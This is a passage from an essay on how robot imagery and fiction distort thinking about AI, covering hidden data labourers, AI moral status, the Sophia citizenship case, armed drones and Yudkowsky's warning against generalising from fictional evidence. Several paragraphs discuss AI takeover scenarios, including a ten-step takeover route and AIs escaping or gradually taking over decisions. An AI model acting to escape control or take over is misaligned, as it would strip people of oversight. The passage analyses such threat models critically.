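The robot image also hides human workers, since a robot on screen looks complete and self-sufficient. Hermann describes people, mostly in poorer countries, who prepare data for AI systems through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, often in precarious conditions. Others check posts for social media companies and suffer psychological harm from the violent material they have to watch.

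Robot stories are more useful on the question of whether an artificial mind could matter morally. The hearing about Data's right to refuse an experiment works because the audience can see who would suffer. An instance of a software AI in a data centre has no face, and thousands of others may be running at once, so few people would think deleting one harmed anybody. *Untold AI* even lists the legal personhood of AI among the subjects that AI professionals can leave for the distant future.

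A human appearance doesn't persuade everyone, though. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports Ladak and Caviola's finding that people doubted whether even very humanlike future AIs would have feelings. Some 44% thought AI could never have them, 31% were unsure, and 25% thought it was possible. A human face can also lead people to credit a robot with too much. Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot named Sophia a citizen in 2017, although its behaviour is limited and scripted. Hermann calls it absurd that a robot should seem to have more rights than Saudi women. Nor would the lack of a face be evidence that an AI in a data centre had no mind.

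The software image can also make people forget about real robots and weapons. An armed drone is in one place, carries its own weapon and is obviously an enemy to anyone it attacks. The features that are wrong for a software AI, according to premise 3, are mostly right for a drone, except that drones usually come in large numbers and don't look human. In the same article where it calls worry about robots a misconception, the Future of Life Institute lists lethal autonomous weapons among the subjects that deserve serious debate. Premise 3 therefore depends on which AI someone fears most. Zador and LeCun, who fear weapons more than a takeover, would have little reason to accept it.

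### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, a member of the AI risk community, warns about learning from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that people respond to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He says they don't believe the stories, but they treat them like historical cases.

Yudkowsky's main objection applies to every story, however carefully researched. A storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give probabilities for several outcomes or admit to not knowing. He parodies a story told in probabilities with a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

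Each extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose one route to an AI takeover has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the previous ones have worked. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The AI might have other routes to takeover, so the total risk could be higher, but we can't work out how much higher from a story about one route.

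This applies to Clippy and Sable as much as to Skynet. *AI 2027* has two endings and many footnotes, but it still has to specify dates, companies and numbers of copies. Working through one path in detail helps test whether a plan holds together, but it doesn't help estimate how often such plans would work.

Yudkowsky also warns that the first example people discuss limits what they think about afterwards. He writes that starting with *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, when people ought to consider many possible kinds of artificial mind. Starting with Clippy has a similar effect, because people then picture a single program that breaks out overnight and think less about slower dangers, in which many AIs gradually take over decisions without any of them escaping.

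Community readers can also treat fiction as evidence, like the journalists Yudkowsky criticises. The LessWrong reader who told future AIs that they were more likely to be CelestAI than Clippy treated two invented characters as known types of AI. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's later dialogues accused him, too, of generalising from fictional evidence.
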